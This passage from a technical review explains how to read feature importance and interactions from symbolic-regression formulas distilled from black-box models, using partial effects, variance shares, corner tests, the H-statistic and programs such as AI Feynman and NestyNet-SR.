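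The paper proposes instead plotting the average prediction as one feature varies and measuring how much this curve, called the partial dependence, moves. The paper says this avoids the problem with repeated features. For the running example, the three curves are 2x₁, 0 and 0.2x₃. The measure handles the two terms in x₁, but it gives x₂ no importance because the effects of x₂ at positive and negative x₁ cancel.

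### Partial effects

De Franca and Aldeia point out that a partial effect, ∂g/∂xⱼ for a formula g, gives a feature's importance as an expression instead of a single number. In the running example, the partial effects are 2 + 3x₂, 3x₁ and 0.2. In the interaction-transformation form, the derivative is a simple sum over the terms, while free-form expressions need symbolic or automatic differentiation.

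Crabbe and colleagues used partial effects to explain a neural network's prediction for one wine. Their two-term formula depends on two weighted sums of the features, z₁ and z₂. Near this wine, it is approximately a constant plus

−0.234z₁ + 0.328z₂.

Crabbe and colleagues suggest one could also judge importance by the weights inside z₁ and z₂, but this is risky. A feature with a weight of 0.21 in z₁ and 0.15 in z₂ would seem to matter in both, although its two effects nearly cancel.

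The partial effects were largest for pH, sulphates and alcohol. LIME's explanation included the same three features, plus free and total sulphur dioxide. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is right about sulphur dioxide, but a few queries to the network that change only those two features would show which is.

Abroshan and colleagues tested such rankings on three synthetic data sets, each with ten features, of which two, four and five mattered respectively. They trained a network on each data set, distilled it into a formula and ranked the features at 1,000 points by the formula's first-order Taylor coefficients, which are the partial effects. Their method ranked the relevant features best on the first data set and was among the best on the second. On the third, it did about as well as the other formula-based methods but worse than SHAP. The test supports using partial effects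 to find relevant features, but it scores only ranks, so it provides little evidence about the size of those effects.

A derivative describes only very small changes. In de Franca and Aldeia's concrete-strength formula, the prediction depends mainly on whether superplasticiser is present, rather than on the amount. Its partial effect is therefore practically zero for both mixtures they analyse, but leaving it out would lower the predicted strength by 5.79.

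### Averaging partial effects

To get one number per feature for the whole model, one can average the size of the partial effect over the inputs:

Iⱼ = E|∂g/∂xⱼ|

This gives 2.17 for x₁, 1.5 for x₂ and 0.2 for x₃. Without the absolute value, x₂ would score zero, because 3x₁ is negative as often as it is positive.

For their global version, Aldeia and de França instead let xⱼ vary and hold the other features at a representative value. If that value is the mean, the scores are 2, 0 and 0.2, and x₂ again seems irrelevant. Averaging over complete rows of data avoids this.

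Like coefficients, these averages depend on the units, so it again helps to multiply each one by its variable's standard deviation. Suppose x₂ only runs from 0 to 0.1. Its average partial effect is still 1.5, because that effect depends on x₁. After scaling, x₂ scores 0.04 and x₃ scores 0.12, which better reflects how little x₂ now changes the output.

A more serious problem is that a small, fast oscillation can dominate the average partial effects. In the body-fat formula from Chen and colleagues, the oscillating neck term moves the prediction by at most 1.6 percentage points for someone weighing 180 pounds. Yet the average partial effect of neck size is about 760 points per centimetre, compared with 1 for abdominal circumference. Measuring fidelity doesn't reveal this problem, because an oscillation that small barely affects the fit.

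### Shares of the variance

Variance shares, also called Sobol indices, depend on how much the output moves rather than how steeply. They have no units. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) gives the standard definition of the first-order share for independent inputs:

Sⱼ = Var(E[f | xⱼ]) / Var(f)

As *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains, this is the expected reduction in the output's variance from fixing xⱼ. The total share also includes every interaction that involves xⱼ:

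Tⱼ = E[Var(f | x₋ⱼ)] / Var(f)

This is the same quantity that limits what a formula can omit.

In the running example, the average output given x₁ is 2x₁, which has a variance of 1.333. Given x₂, the average is always zero, and given x₃ it is 0.2x₃, which has a variance of 0.013. The variance of f is 2.347, so the first-order shares are 57%, 0% and 0.6%. By this measure, x₃ ranks above x₂, even though x₂ is part of the term 3x₁x₂, which accounts for the other 43%. The total shares are 99%, 43% and 0.6%, which add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts towards both x₁ and x₂.

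| Reading | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in the seven-node formula | yes | yes | no |
| Coefficient of its own term | 2 | none | 0.2 |
| Partial effect at (0.5, −0.8, 0.5) | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute partial effect | 2.17 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| First-order variance share | 57% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Total variance share | 99% | 43% | 0.6% |

For some formulas, the shares can be calculated directly from the coefficients. *Numerical Investigation of Preferential Flow Paths in Enzymatically Induced Calcite Precipitation* (2025) does this for polynomials whose terms are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Each term's share is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients. The standardised library terms from the LASSO example meet these conditions, and their weights of 1.155, 1.0 and 0.115 give shares of 57%, 43% and 0.6%.

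For any other formula, one can estimate the shares by sampling. A method due to Jansen, one of those that *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* mentions, draws an input x and makes a copy x′ in which only xⱼ has a new random value. Then

Tⱼ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f)).

This method needs only outputs, so it works on both the black box and the formula. For 1,000 sampled inputs and 125 features, it takes 126,000 queries. Comparing the black box's shares with the formula's is a good check on a distilled formula because it shows which features the formula has dropped or exaggerated.

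The shares depend heavily on the input distribution. If x₁ ran from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, the first-order share of x₂ would rise from 0% to 56% and that of x₁ would fall to 25%, although the function is the same. The share of x₂ is zero here because x₁ is centred at zero, so it doesn't mean that x₂ can safely be ignored. Total shares are a better basis for deciding which features to drop.

Variance shares can also hide features that matter greatly to a few people. Chen and colleagues highlight that their body-mass formula kept the loss of a father, which applies to only 2% of the children, but a feature's survival in the search doesn't show how much it contributes. Suppose that this loss raised body mass index by 3 units. The published errors imply a total variance of about 5.7 at age eight, so the feature's share would be only 3%. The partial effect is a better measure for such a feature.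 For a yes-or-no feature, this is the change in output between no and yes.

### Checking importances against known equations

Aldeia and de França built the main benchmark for these readings. They took 100 physics equations, generated 1,000 noiseless training rows from each and fitted ten kinds of model. Two were symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA, and the others included linear regression, a neural network and random forests. They then applied explanation methods such as SHAP, LIME and partial effects to each fitted model and to the true equation. They compared only explanations of the same type, because a SHAP value and a partial effect measure different things.

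For single predictions, the symbolic models gave the explanations closest to the truth with every explanation method except LIME. For whole-model importance, they had the lowest squared errors with every method. Computing a global explanation from partial effects took a median of less than a second for both symbolic programs, while SHAP took 12 seconds on Operon's formulas and 25 on ITEA's.

The benchmark's other measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is much less informative. For a true list of importances e and an estimated list φ, it is

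e·φ / (‖e‖ ‖φ‖),

which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Most models scored close to 1 on global importance, but random importances already scored 0.80 to 0.90. Global importances are never negative, so any two lists point in broadly similar directions. In the running example, swapping the scores of x₁ and x₂ still gives 0.94, and giving x₂ a score of zero gives 0.82. With partial effects, linear regression had a median of 0.99 and Operon 0.98, although Operon's predictions were far more accurate.

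One of the benchmark's robustness measures, infidelity, also looks doubtful now. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations to see which quality measures would detect the damage. Infidelity failed to detect shuffling.

The choice of equations also favours symbolic regression, since each true model is a short formula. At least one of the two programs recovered the exact equation in about 42% of cases, and an exact formula gives perfect explanations. A trained network may not be expressible as a short formula. However, the median formula had 50 nodes for Operon and 100 for ITEA, so many good explanations came from formulas too long for most people to want to read. Accurate importances don't require a short formula, because a computer can differentiate a long one.

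### When the formula uses the wrong features

Aldeia and de França also tried four harder problems. One of them, Korns-11, has five features, x, y, z, v and w, but only x matters:

6.87 + 11 cos(7.23x³)

A typical formula from ITEA was a sum of nine cosines that used all five features. At some points, its partial effect for x was zero while its partial effects for one or two irrelevant features were large. A typical formula from Operon included only one irrelevant feature, but its partial effects were hardly better, with a median cosine similarity of 0.05 to the true ones.

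No method had much chance of learning the function from these data. At x = 10, the cosine completes a cycle every 0.003 units, but 1,000 random points between −50 and 10 are 0.06 apart on average. A constant prediction would have a mean absolute error of about 7.0, lower than ITEA's 7.67 and Operon's 7.26, so neither had learned anything and their expressions could not show which features mattered. In distillation, the analyst could instead send many queries close to x = 0, where the cosine changes slowly.

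Another of the four problems, Pagie-1, is more worrying because both programs fitted it almost perfectly. The equation is

1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴).

Yet the SHAP values from ITEA's formulas had a cosine similarity of −0.61 to the true values, and the partial effects from Operon's formulas had a similarity of 0.85 to the true effects. A likely reason for the error in the partial effects is that the function is nearly flat over most of its range. At x = 4 its slope is 0.004, so an error too small to affect the fit can reverse the slope's sign. Feature rankings may therefore be unreliable where all the partial effects are close to zero.

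### What the test on linear functions measured

In Crabbe and colleagues' importance test, where their formula had an error of 0.02 and LIME and SHAP both had 0.66, the black box was

f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃,

with random positive weights and each feature uniform between 0 and 1. They scaled the weights to a total length of 1 and treated them as the true importances at every input.

The SHAP value of feature j here is βⱼ(xⱼ − 0.5), so a correct SHAP value can differ from the weight βⱼ. At the input (0.25, 0.75, 0.5), for example, the three values are −0.25β₁, 0.25β₂ and 0.

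SHAP would have an error of about 0.66 even if it worked perfectly. Each difference from the mean is as likely to be negative as positive, so after scaling to length 1, the list of SHAP values is on average at right angles to the weights. The expected squared distance between two such lists is 2, which averages to 0.67 over three features.

LIME scored the same, probably because it sorts each feature into bins by default. Each coefficient then compares being inside a bin with being outside it, so its sign also depends on whether the feature's value is high or low.

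Converting the answers to the same scale would remove the problem. When Selbæk and Hammer compare LIME with SHAP, they do this by multiplying each LIME slope by xⱼ − x̄ⱼ, where x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. Conversely, dividing each SHAP value by xⱼ − 0.5 recovers the weights exactly, which is better than an error of 0.02. The test shows that Crabbe and colleagues' method can recover a linear function approximately, but four queries would be enough to recover one exactly.

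### Correlated features

All these readings become harder to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose a black box computes x₁ + x₂, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Each feature has a first-order share of 97.5%, because its value nearly determines the other's, but a total share of only 2.5%, because it adds little once the other is known. For independent features, the total share is never smaller than the first-order share.

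A search for a short formula will probably keep only one of the two features. The best formula with x₁ alone is 1.95x₁, with a fidelity R² of 0.975. Its partial effects are 1.95 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the black box's are 1 for each. The coefficient on x₁ combines the effects of both features, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the black box ignores x₂.

When features are exactly related, the choice of which ones appear in the expression is arbitrary. *Creating Powerful and Interpretable Models with Regression Networks* (2021) gives the example z = x + y, where x = 2y + 3. The formula 3y + 3 fits just as well without x. Which is simpler depends on the measure, since x + y has fewer nodes and 3y + 3 has fewer features.

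Chen and colleagues found that, without pruning, PySR's search for a body-fat formula converged on weight and abdominal circumference, which largely duplicate each other. Their own program picks one representative from each group of correlated features, so a feature missing from its formula may still be related to the outcome. For example, its short formula for students' final maths grades includes the second-term grade but not the first-term one.

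Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Descriptor Non-Uniqueness in Symbolic Regression*, measured how many formulas remain plausible in such a case. The data were the magnetic moments of 88 alloys, each described by 17 properties of its elements, many of them correlated. SISSO, a library method, screened 242 million candidate terms down to 400 and chose the best pair. Bhattacharjee then calculated a probability for each of the 79,800 possible pairs. The best pair had a probability of 53% and the next 21%, and the eight most probable pairs together reached 95%.

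The top two pairs share one term. Their other terms have a correlation of 0.943, and one is the other multiplied by the number of valence electrons of one element. Both pairs contain the same six properties, so a reader who checks only which features appear would get the same answer from either, even though the partial effects differ. The choice of pair was also unstable. When Bhattacharjee repeated the analysis on five subsets of the data, two of the selected pairs included terms that were not among the original 400.

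These probabilities apply only to the 400 screened terms and treat every pair as equally likely in advance, so they probably understate the uncertainty. They are still more informative than a single formula. An analyst who hasn't calculated them can replace a feature in the formula with its closest substitute, refit the constants and see how much the fidelity falls.

More noise makes correlated features harder to tell apart. In a simulation with the equation y = 1.5x₁ − x₂ plus noise, Bhattacharjee added a decoy feature correlated with x₁. With 80 rows, the most probable pair of features was almost always correct at correlations up to 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99 and the highest noise level, it was correct 83.5% of the time. A black box's outputs have no noise, but if no short formula matches the model exactly, the remaining error can also make correlated features hard to tell apart.

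Distillation has another advantage here, because the analyst can choose inputs that break the correlation. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently, the best formula with x₁ alone has an R² of only 0.5, so the search is likely to keep both. However, as with uniform sampling in general, the model may not have been trained on such combinations.

### Pruning duplicate terms

Besides its pairwise check for near-duplicate terms, *AutoSINDy* has a stricter option that regresses each new candidate on all the accepted terms together. This would catch x₁ + x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are already in the library. With either check, the order of the candidates partly determines which features can appear in the formula. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a similar dependence on order in a method that decorrelates features one after another, and compares this dependence to the Rashomon effect.

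*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports a stress test of pruning on a library of six correct terms, four near-copies of them and four irrelevant terms. Even when the copies had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals, the method kept exactly one version of each correct term in all 15 runs. This is a good result for prediction, but the test counted keeping a copy as a success, so it doesn't show that the method can identify which feature the model uses.

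### Screening features before the search

Irrelevant features are a separate problem. Ye and Li (2024), in *Ab Initio Nonparametric Variable Selection for Scalable Symbolic Regression with Large p*, note that most symbolic regression methods had been tested on ten features or fewer, with no irrelevant ones. They first screen the features with a method that assumes no particular form for the relationship, then search for a formula using only those that remain. They report that this screening consistently improved 19 symbolic regression methods on data sets with many features.

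Irrelevant features still cause problems for recent programs. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) introduces a program that uses a transformer to guide the search, and tests it on physics equations with and without dummy features. The dummy features lowered the rate of exact recovery on some groups of equations but did not change the ranking of the leading methods.

The choice of screening score matters as much as the search that follows. In the running example, x₂ has no correlation with the output and a first-order share of zero, so a screen that scores features one at a time would discard it and make the interaction impossible to find. A screen that uses total shares would keep x₂, whose total share is 43%. An analyst can estimate total shares directly from a black box with Jansen's method before searching for a formula.

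Even this screen can fail when features are correlated. In the example with x₁ + x₂, both features have a total share of 2.5%, so a 5% threshold would remove both and leave nothing to explain the output. Drawing each new value independently of the other features, as Jansen's method normally does, raises each total share to 26%, but some of those queries will again combine values that never occur together in real data. The analyst can instead keep the realistic inputs and remove one feature at a time, recalculating the shares after each removal. After x₂ is removed, x₁ accounts for nearly all the variation that the remaining features can explain, so it passes the threshold.

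## Finding interactions between features

If a feature's total variance share is larger than its first-order share, the feature takes part in an interaction. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, this is true of x₁ and x₂. With three features, it is easy to guess which ones interact, but 20 features form 190 pairs, and the shares don't identify which pairs interact.

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, a definition that *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) credits to Friedman and Popescu. For a smooth function, this means that the mixed partial derivative is not zero everywhere. In the running example, the partial effect of x₁ is 2 + 3x₂, and differentiating that with respect to x₂ gives

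∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = 3.

The mixed derivatives of f with respect to x₁ and x₃ and with respect to x₂ and x₃ are zero everywhere, so f is the sum of a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₃. If all three mixed derivatives were zero, f would be additively separable.

An analyst who can only query the black box can compare four corners of a rectangle instead:

f(a, b) − f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b) + f(a₀, b₀)

The corner test adds the model's outputs at two opposite corners of a rectangle in x₁ and x₂, then subtracts the outputs at the other two. The result is zero for any sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. In the running example, with x₃ = 0 and corners at −1 and 1, it is 5 − (−1) − (−5) + 1 = 12, which is the mixed derivative times the area of the rectangle. The test also works on decision trees. Their outputs jump between constant values, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even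 if the trees contain strong interactions.

### The output scale

A product of two positive features contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, doesn't. Similarly, the features in a Cox model interact in the risk but not in the log of the risk.

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used for the model's output, and this is common with classifiers. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are x₁ + x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if x₂ is 0, but only from 0.73 to 0.88 if x₂ is 1. The features interact in the probability but not in the log-odds. Either scale is valid, but a claim that two features interact needs to specify which one it uses.

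Some interactions are present on every scale. If some function F turned the running example into a sum, F(f) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃), then by the chain rule the ratio of the partial effects of x₁ and x₃ would be u₁′(x₁)/u₃′(x₃), which doesn't depend on x₂. The actual ratio is (2 + 3x₂)/0.2, so no such F exists. Without the term 0.2x₃, taking the logarithm would give a sum, at least where x₁ and 2 + 3x₂ are both positive. Over the full range, the logarithm would fail even without that term, because the effect of x₁ changes sign with x₂ and no order-preserving change of scale can remove a change of sign.

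### Reading interactions from the formula

The quickest way to find interactions is to look for features that appear together in a finished formula. *GoodRegressor* (2025) automates this by finding features that share a product or quotient and scoring each combination by how often it appears and how large its coefficients are.

But a shared product doesn't always mean an interaction, and an interaction doesn't need a product:

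| Function | Contains x₁x₂ as written? | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁x₂ | yes | 3 |
| log(x₁x₂) | yes | 0 |
| (x₁ − x₂)/(x₁x₂) | yes | 0 |
| sin(x₁ + x₂) | no | −sin(x₁ + x₂) |
| 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 1.5x₁² − 1.5x₂² | no | 3 |

The third row comes from a physics equation that puzzled Schnur, in *Learning Symbolic Models for Interpretability in Healthcare Applications*. The equation is

Gm₁m₂(r₁ − r₂)/(r₁r₂),

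where r₁ and r₂ seem to interact. Expanded, it becomes Gm₁m₂/r₂ − Gm₁m₂/r₁, and the interaction disappears. Schnur decided to count only interactions in the expanded version and left the general question open. The mixed derivative answers it, because it is the same however the formula is written. Expanding alone isn't enough, since sin(x₁ + x₂) has no brackets to multiply out.

A similar problem affects the three-layer trees of Abroshan and colleagues, who suggest that features connected to the same middle node may interact. In the tree for the running example,

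f = 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² + (2x₁ − 1.5x₁² − 1.5x₂² + 0.2x₃),

all three features share the second node, yet x₃ interacts with nothing. Features at a node interact only if the function above the node is curved, and here that function passes the sum on unchanged.

The number of product terms is also an unreliable measure of the number of interactions. Kumar and Sumitra's library can express sin(x₁ + x₂) only as sin x₁ cos x₂ + cos x₁ sin x₂, which uses two terms for one interaction. The library has no products of three features, so a formula built from it can't contain a three-way interaction even if the black box does.

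*SeqMaestro* (2026), a program that finds formulas for DNA sequence data with PySR, plots each feature's Shapley value against the feature itself, with one dot per sequence. The dots form a curve if the feature enters the formula alone and a band if it interacts with another feature. In the running example, the Shapley value of x₁ is 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂, because the method splits the interaction equally between the two features. At x₁ = 1 the dots spread from 0.5 to 3.5, while those for x₃ lie on the line 0.2x₃. The plot doesn't show which feature x₁ interacts with, but colouring the dots by another feature often will. If the features are correlated, the analyst should also check how the software averages over unknown features, because some versions condition on the known ones, which produces bands even for x₁ + x₂.

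### Second-order terms and the wine example

A formula that is too complicated to read may still be easy to differentiate. One can then approximate it near a chosen input with a second-order Taylor expansion, where the coefficient of each product xᵢxⱼ is the mixed derivative at that input.

Crabbe and colleagues did this for the wine whose feature importances they had compared with LIME's. Near this wine, the second-order terms of their formula in z₁ and z₂, its two weighted sums of the 11 features, are

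0.0623z₁² − 0.0002z₂².

They ignored z₂² because its coefficient is so small, and read the interactions from the weights in z₁. They concluded that fixed acidity interacts with density, sulphates and alcohol but not with pH, although pH is one of the most important features for this wine. (They call fixed acidity x₁, but the numbers they give the other features match a list in which x₁ is volatile acidity, so the label may be a slip.)

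These interactions are important only compared with those in z₂². Crabbe and colleagues define z₁ as the weighted sum divided by the length of its weight list and by √11, so the coefficient of any one product of features can't exceed 0.0623/11, or about 0.006. The features run from 0 to 1, and the published errors imply that wine quality has a standard deviation of about 0.14 on the scale used, so even the strongest possible pair would matter little near this wine.

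The form of the surrogate also restricts which interactions it can represent. If z = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, the square cz² contains the term 2cvᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair, so the strength of each interaction is proportional to the product of two weights, and eleven weights determine all 55 strengths. If acidity interacts with both density and alcohol in the surrogate, then density and alcohol must interact there too, even if they don't in the network. A feature with a weight near zero, as pH seems to have in z₁, can't interact with anything through that term.

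A ridge function can even report an interaction where the black box has none. Take the black box x₁² + x₂², with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best quadratic function of x₁ + x₂ is

0.29(x₁ + x₂)² + 0.43(x₁ + x₂) − 0.10,

with a fidelity R² of 0.96, about as high as many of the published ones. Multiplied out, it contains 0.57x₁x₂. The black box is curved in each feature separately, and a single ridge function can't be curved in x₁ and x₂ without also making them interact. A second ridge function could cancel the false interaction, but a search that stops at a fidelity of 0.95 would never add one.

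Querying the black box at the four corners of the unit square is enough to expose the error. The black box returns 2, 1, 1 and 0, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which means the features don't interact across these points. Crabbe and colleagues don't report such a check for the wine network, so some of the interactions they list may come from the ridge form.

### Splitting the problem before searching

The analyst can test for interactions before searching for a formula. Features that don't interact can then go into separate searches, each with fewer variables.

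Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, built a symbolic regression program around this idea. The program first trains a neural network on the data, because the tests need outputs at inputs that the data don't contain. (For distillation, the black box can supply these outputs itself.) To test whether two features are additively separable, it fixes reference values c₁ and c₂, usually the averages, and calculates

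f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, x₂) + f(c₁, c₂)

at every data point. This is the corner test with one corner fixed. For a product of two separate functions, it calculates

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂)/f(c₁, c₂).

The program accepts a split if the typical mismatch, relative to the size of the output, is less than ten times the network's validation error. It then runs again on each part.

In the running example, the first test separates x₃ from the other two features but doesn't separate x₁ from x₂, because the mismatch is 3x₁x₂, typically 65% of the size of the output. The second test should split what remains into x₁ and 2 + 3x₂, but with the averages as reference values, it divides by f(0, 0) = 0. Using a different reference point, such as c₁ = 1, fixes this and leaves only three one-variable searches. Udrescu and Tegmark mostly avoided this problem because their test data came from ranges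 such as 1 to 5.

AI Feynman rediscovered Newton's law of gravitation from data with nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. Matching physical units reduced these to six. Using a neural network, the program then found that the output depended on two pairs of coordinates only through their differences, which left four variables. Another test split off the ratio of the masses as a factor, and polynomial fits solved both parts. The program needed a million data points and about 100 minutes. Schmidt and Lipson's program Eureqa didn't find the law. On a set of 100 physics equations, AI Feynman found all of them and Eureqa found 71.

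The error threshold limits which interactions the program can detect. The networks' errors were between 0.001% and 0.1% of the output's typical size, so the program could miss interactions as large as 0.01% to 1% of that size. This is harmless for most purposes, but with a less accurate network the program would miss larger interactions.

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) added tests based on the network's gradients. One checks whether several features affect the output only through a single combined quantity. In the running example, the partial effects of x₁ and x₂ are 2 + 3x₂ and 3x₁. Their ratio doesn't depend on x₃, so x₁ and x₂ can be replaced by one variable, x₁(2 + 3x₂). Another test checks whether a function of two features is additive on some output scale, F[g(x₁) + h(x₂)], by testing whether the ratio of the two partial effects is a function of x₁ times a function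 of x₂.

Checking this requires second derivatives of the logarithm of the ratio, so Udrescu and colleagues warn that the network must have smooth activation functions. A network built from ReLUs, the common activation that is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones, is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero within each piece, so a test based on them cannot detect the network's interactions.

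The new version also tolerated noise much better. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the outputs, it solved 73 of the 100 equations, while the old version solved none. The old version solved 39 when the noise was 0.01. Udrescu and colleagues argue that a network that has fitted noise will look less separable than the true function, so the program will miss a formula rather than invent one. That is reassuring for an analyst looking for a law, but one looking for interactions would see false ones. In distillation, these interactions are part of the black box, but the analyst learns nothing about the world from them.

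### NestyNet-SR

Second derivatives are hard to estimate because they magnify small errors. Suppose a network has learned the running example plus an error of 0.01 sin(20x₁) sin(20x₂). The error changes the output by at most 0.01 but the mixed derivative by up to 4, which is more than the true value of 3. The corner test is much less sensitive. Over the full rectangle, the same error changes its result of 12 by at most 0.04.

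Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, published in August, tackle this with a more accurate network. NestyNet's derivatives have exact formulas, and its mixed derivatives were typically about 1,200 times as accurate as those of an ordinary network, or 370 times after extra training of the ordinary one. Their program, NestyNet-SR, uses these derivatives to test for sums and products. Two features belong to separate factors if

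f · ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ − (∂f/∂x₁)(∂f/∂x₂) = 0.

For x₁(2 + 3x₂), this is 3x₁(2 + 3x₂) − (2 + 3x₂) · 3x₁, which is zero. Adding 0.2x₃ to the function changes the result to 0.6x₃, so the test would miss the product because of this small term. To avoid this, the program holds the other features at their medians during the test (here x₃ = 0) and looks for products with a constant added, such as 1 + x₁x₂.

If the program finds no split, it tries 15 transformations of the output, including the logarithm, the square root and the sine. This helps it find formulas, but a reader has to convert the result back to the original scale before listing its interactions.

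NestyNet-SR recovered all 120 equations in the AI Feynman benchmark from noiseless data, which Ibata and colleagues believe nobody had done before. It used only 2,000 training and 2,000 validation points per equation, and took a median of six minutes on one processor core. It also knew the physical units of every variable, which a credit-scoring model, for example, couldn't provide. With noise, it recovered fewer:

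| Noise, relative to the output's standard deviation | Default selection | Statistical selection | Statistical selection with committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 103 | 110 |
| 1% | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| 10% | 56 | 54 | 62 |

Statistical selection accepts a more complex formula only if it does reliably better on data not used in the search. The committee also runs searches on other samples, so part of its advantage comes from having more data, and it takes five to eight times as much computation.

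The first row is the closest to distillation, since a black box's outputs contain no noise. But it is a best case, because the benchmark consists of short physics formulas that split up well, and a trained network may not split at all. Trying every possible split also becomes impractical with many features, since 10 features can be divided into two groups in 511 ways and 30 features in about 540 million. Testing pairs takes much less computation, with 435 mixed derivatives for 30 features, and is enough to find additive splits.

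### Interaction graphs and dedicated detectors

The results of pairwise tests form a graph in which each node is a feature and a line joins each pair that interacts. In the running example, a line joins x₁ and x₂, and x₃ has no lines. Groups with no lines between them are additively separable if the features can vary freely, so the graph shows which features need to be in the same search.

Schnur tried to predict such graphs from data before any formula search, using either ordinary (Pearson) correlation or distance correlation, which can also detect nonlinear relationships. Schnur tested both measures on eight physics equations and scored each predicted graph by F1, which combines the share of predicted lines that are right with the share of true lines found. The scores were between 0.80 and 1 on the first seven equations. On the hardest, which contains r₁ and r₂, they were 0.15 for Pearson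 correlation and 0.43 for distance correlation.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all the pairs of features in the test equations interact. In six of the eight equations every pair interacts, and in the other two all pairs but one do, so a method that simply reported every pair as interacting would find every interaction and make very few mistakes. Those six equations are also pure products of powers, which have no interactions on a logarithmic scale. A harder test would include many pairs that don't interact, as most real data sets probably do.

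Statisticians have tools designed for this task. The best known is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It starts from partial dependence, the average output as one or two features vary. If two features don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of the two separate ones. With all averages centred at zero,

H² = Σ (f₁₂ − f₁ − f₂)² / Σ f₁₂².

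For x₁ and x₂ in the running example, f₁₂ is 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, f₁ is 2x₁ and f₂ is zero. H² is therefore 1/2.33 = 0.43, and H is 0.65. For x₁ and x₃, H is zero. The H-statistic depends only on a model's outputs, so one can calculate it for both the black box and the formula and compare the values.

*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) lists weaknesses of the H-statistic. H measures a pair's interaction relative to the pair's joint effect, so it can be large for pairs that hardly matter. For example, if a black box contained the term 0.001x₄x₅ and used x₄ and x₅ nowhere else, that pair would score 1, the maximum. There is also no standard threshold for a large value, and H is unreliable when features are highly correlated. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes how to calibrate H by refitting the model on artificial data without interactions and seeing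 how large H becomes by chance.

Recent work on detectors includes *SAILS* (2026), which analyses interactions with surrogate models. It is still unclear how symbolic regression compares with such methods. The synthetic tests by Crabbe and colleagues and by Abroshan and colleagues score fit and feature importance, not whether the formulas contain the right interactions. A useful benchmark would give both kinds of method the same black boxes and count the true and false pairs each finds. Until such a benchmark exists, it makes sense to use a detector to find candidate pairs and a formula to describe them, since an H of 0.65 doesn't show that the effect of x₁ changes sign at x₂ = −2/3.

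### Interaction or curvature?

If x₂ equals x₁ in every record, no method can determine from those data whether a model contains 3x₁x₂ (an interaction) or 3x₁² (a curved effect of one feature).

Features don't have to be identical for their separate curved effects to look like an interaction. If two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the expression 0.50(x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant reproduces 99% of the variation in x₁x₂ without any interaction. An expression of this form reproduces 64% at a correlation of 0.5, and none if the features are independent. Conversely, a search that favours short formulas may choose x₁x₂, which has three nodes, to describe two curved effects. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* similarly warns that an if-then rule with several features may only reflect the separate effects of correlated features.

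The analyst can test a black box for an interaction between x₁ and x₂ by querying it at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding the outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and subtracting the other two gives 12 for 3x₁x₂ and 0 for 3x₁². If the model had to extrapolate to points like (1, −1), however, an interaction found this way is a property of the model that the data neither support nor contradict. To check whether the data can distinguish the two forms, one can replace the product in the formula with x₁² and x₂², refit the constants and compare the fidelity on real records.

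Ibata and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied whether the accelerations due to gas and stars affect a real galaxy's rotation only through one weighted sum. Within each galaxy, the two accelerations change together along a thin curve, so only differences between galaxies show what happens when one changes without the other. A law based on a weighted sum predicted new galaxies to within a factor of about 1.3, while a network free to use the two inputs in any way was typically off by a factor of 4.5.

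They then replaced the measured outputs with ones calculated from a known law that contained the weighted sum. Without noise, the derivative test found the sum and gave exactly the right weight. With realistic noise, the test did not confirm the sum, because the network's derivatives across the thin curves depended mainly on its own smoothness. Most searches described so far would have returned a formula from the noisy data anyway, and its products and squares would have looked as definite as those from good data.

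## What a short formula leaves out

A formula looks equally definite for inputs where it is right and inputs where it is wrong. Its fidelity score doesn't help a reader tell them apart, because the score is a single number for all the inputs.

### Rare regions

Suppose the black box computes the running example with one addition:

f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, plus 1 if x₁ is above 0.98

The original formula, which lacks the jump, still has a fidelity R² of about 0.996, but it is wrong by 1 on the 1% of inputs that the jump affects. Leaving out the jump lowers R² less than leaving out 0.2x₃ does, because it adds 0.010 to the mean squared error rather than 0.013. Yet the 0.2x₃ term never changes the output by more than 0.2.

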